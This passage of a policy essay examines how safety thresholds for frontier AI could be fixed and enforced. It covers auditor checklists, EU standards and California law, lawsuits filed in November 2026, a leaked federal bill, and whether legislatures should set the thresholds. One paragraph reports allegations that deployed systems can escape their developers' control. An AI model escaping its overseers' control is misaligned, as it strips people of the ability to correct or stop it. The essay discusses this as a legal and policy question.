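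Auditors could settle on common numbers without a court ruling. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has had little time to develop any for frontier AI. An auditor who must say whether a developer "substantially complied" with a promise of adequate testing will need some way to judge adequacy, such as a minimum number of test runs. Because there are only a few large developers to audit, a handful of firms may do most of the audits, and one firm's checklist could become the usual one. Auditors and vendors aimed for an impact ratio of 0.80 under New York City's hiring law, although that law also set no minimum.

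Standards bodies could then copy whatever text is most developed. Under the AI Act, providers may rely on the Code of Practice only until an official European standard replaces it. A provider that meets the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers, a stronger benefit than the code offers. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards, so a number from the European standard could appear in frameworks that California enforces.

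Some of this borrowing has begun. The four risks in OpenAI's governance framework match the four in the European code, so California may be able to enforce commitments that OpenAI wrote with that code in mind. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet one of the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

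### The lawsuits of November 2026

Four nonprofits asked a court to go much further on November 12, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The challenged practices include deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks or can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, the site had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

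The plaintiffs contend that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, which would make any threshold in a framework inadequate, and they do not argue for better thresholds. Much of their evidence is the developers' own warnings. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements show that the companies expected danger, but they are weaker evidence that any particular practice is unlawful. A developer's lawyers may conclude from the suit that its next framework should describe the risks less frankly.

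A judge unwilling to freeze an entire industry might still want to issue a narrower order, and the companies' frameworks would be a convenient basis for one. A developer that broke such an order could be in contempt of court, which is more serious than a $1 million penalty, and it could not loosen the order by revising the framework on its website.

Private plaintiffs may also be able to enforce SB 53 through the unfair competition statute. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. The act provides for injunctions in whistleblower cases but has no provision on injunctions to enforce the framework and reporting duties. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's supreme court let customers use the unfair competition statute to sue over violations of a federal banking law that no longer allowed private suits. Whether the same reasoning applies to SB 53 is untested.

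California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI separately a few days later. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the case also concerns deceptive safety claims. Bot Mutiny lists a case by Florida, which has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and another that eight states brought in October. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

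### The disputed federal bill

Congress could displace much of this. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, whereas Anthropic accepted that burden itself for Opus 4.

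The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the provision's wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad override could remove the duty to follow a published framework before Illinois's first audit. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, would then decide what to take up.

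The federal approach is voluntary for now. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out in 2026.

### Should the law set the thresholds itself?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues propose policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Companies would not control these legal triggers, so the developer in the hypothetical could not have moved such a threshold in June. A milestone in law would also apply equally to every developer, so no company would fall behind a less careful rival by complying.

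Anthropic disagreed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), arguing that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, but the record since then supports its claim about evaluation methods. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it, and two models beat the AI Security Institute's hardest network in every completed run soon after the institute built it. A legislature that had written either test into a statute in 2025 would have needed to amend the law almost at once.

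A legislature could also let an official choose the number. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a federal order on frontier models that left the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can update a number faster than a legislature, but companies would then need to lobby only one person.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bengio and colleagues want capability milestones, while Anthropic objects mainly to prescribing how capabilities are measured. A statute could describe a dangerous capability in words and leave the tests to an agency. But someone would still have to decide whether a model had reached it, and the trial with 153 novices showed that even a careful study can be inconclusive.

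The problem in the hypothetical is partly timing, which a legislature could address without choosing a number. It could provide that a loosened threshold applies only to models whose training starts after the developer publishes the change. The model that scored 65 percent would then have needed the stronger safeguards, whatever the company decided in June. However, a developer that discovered a real mistake in its threshold would have to apply the mistaken threshold to one more model.
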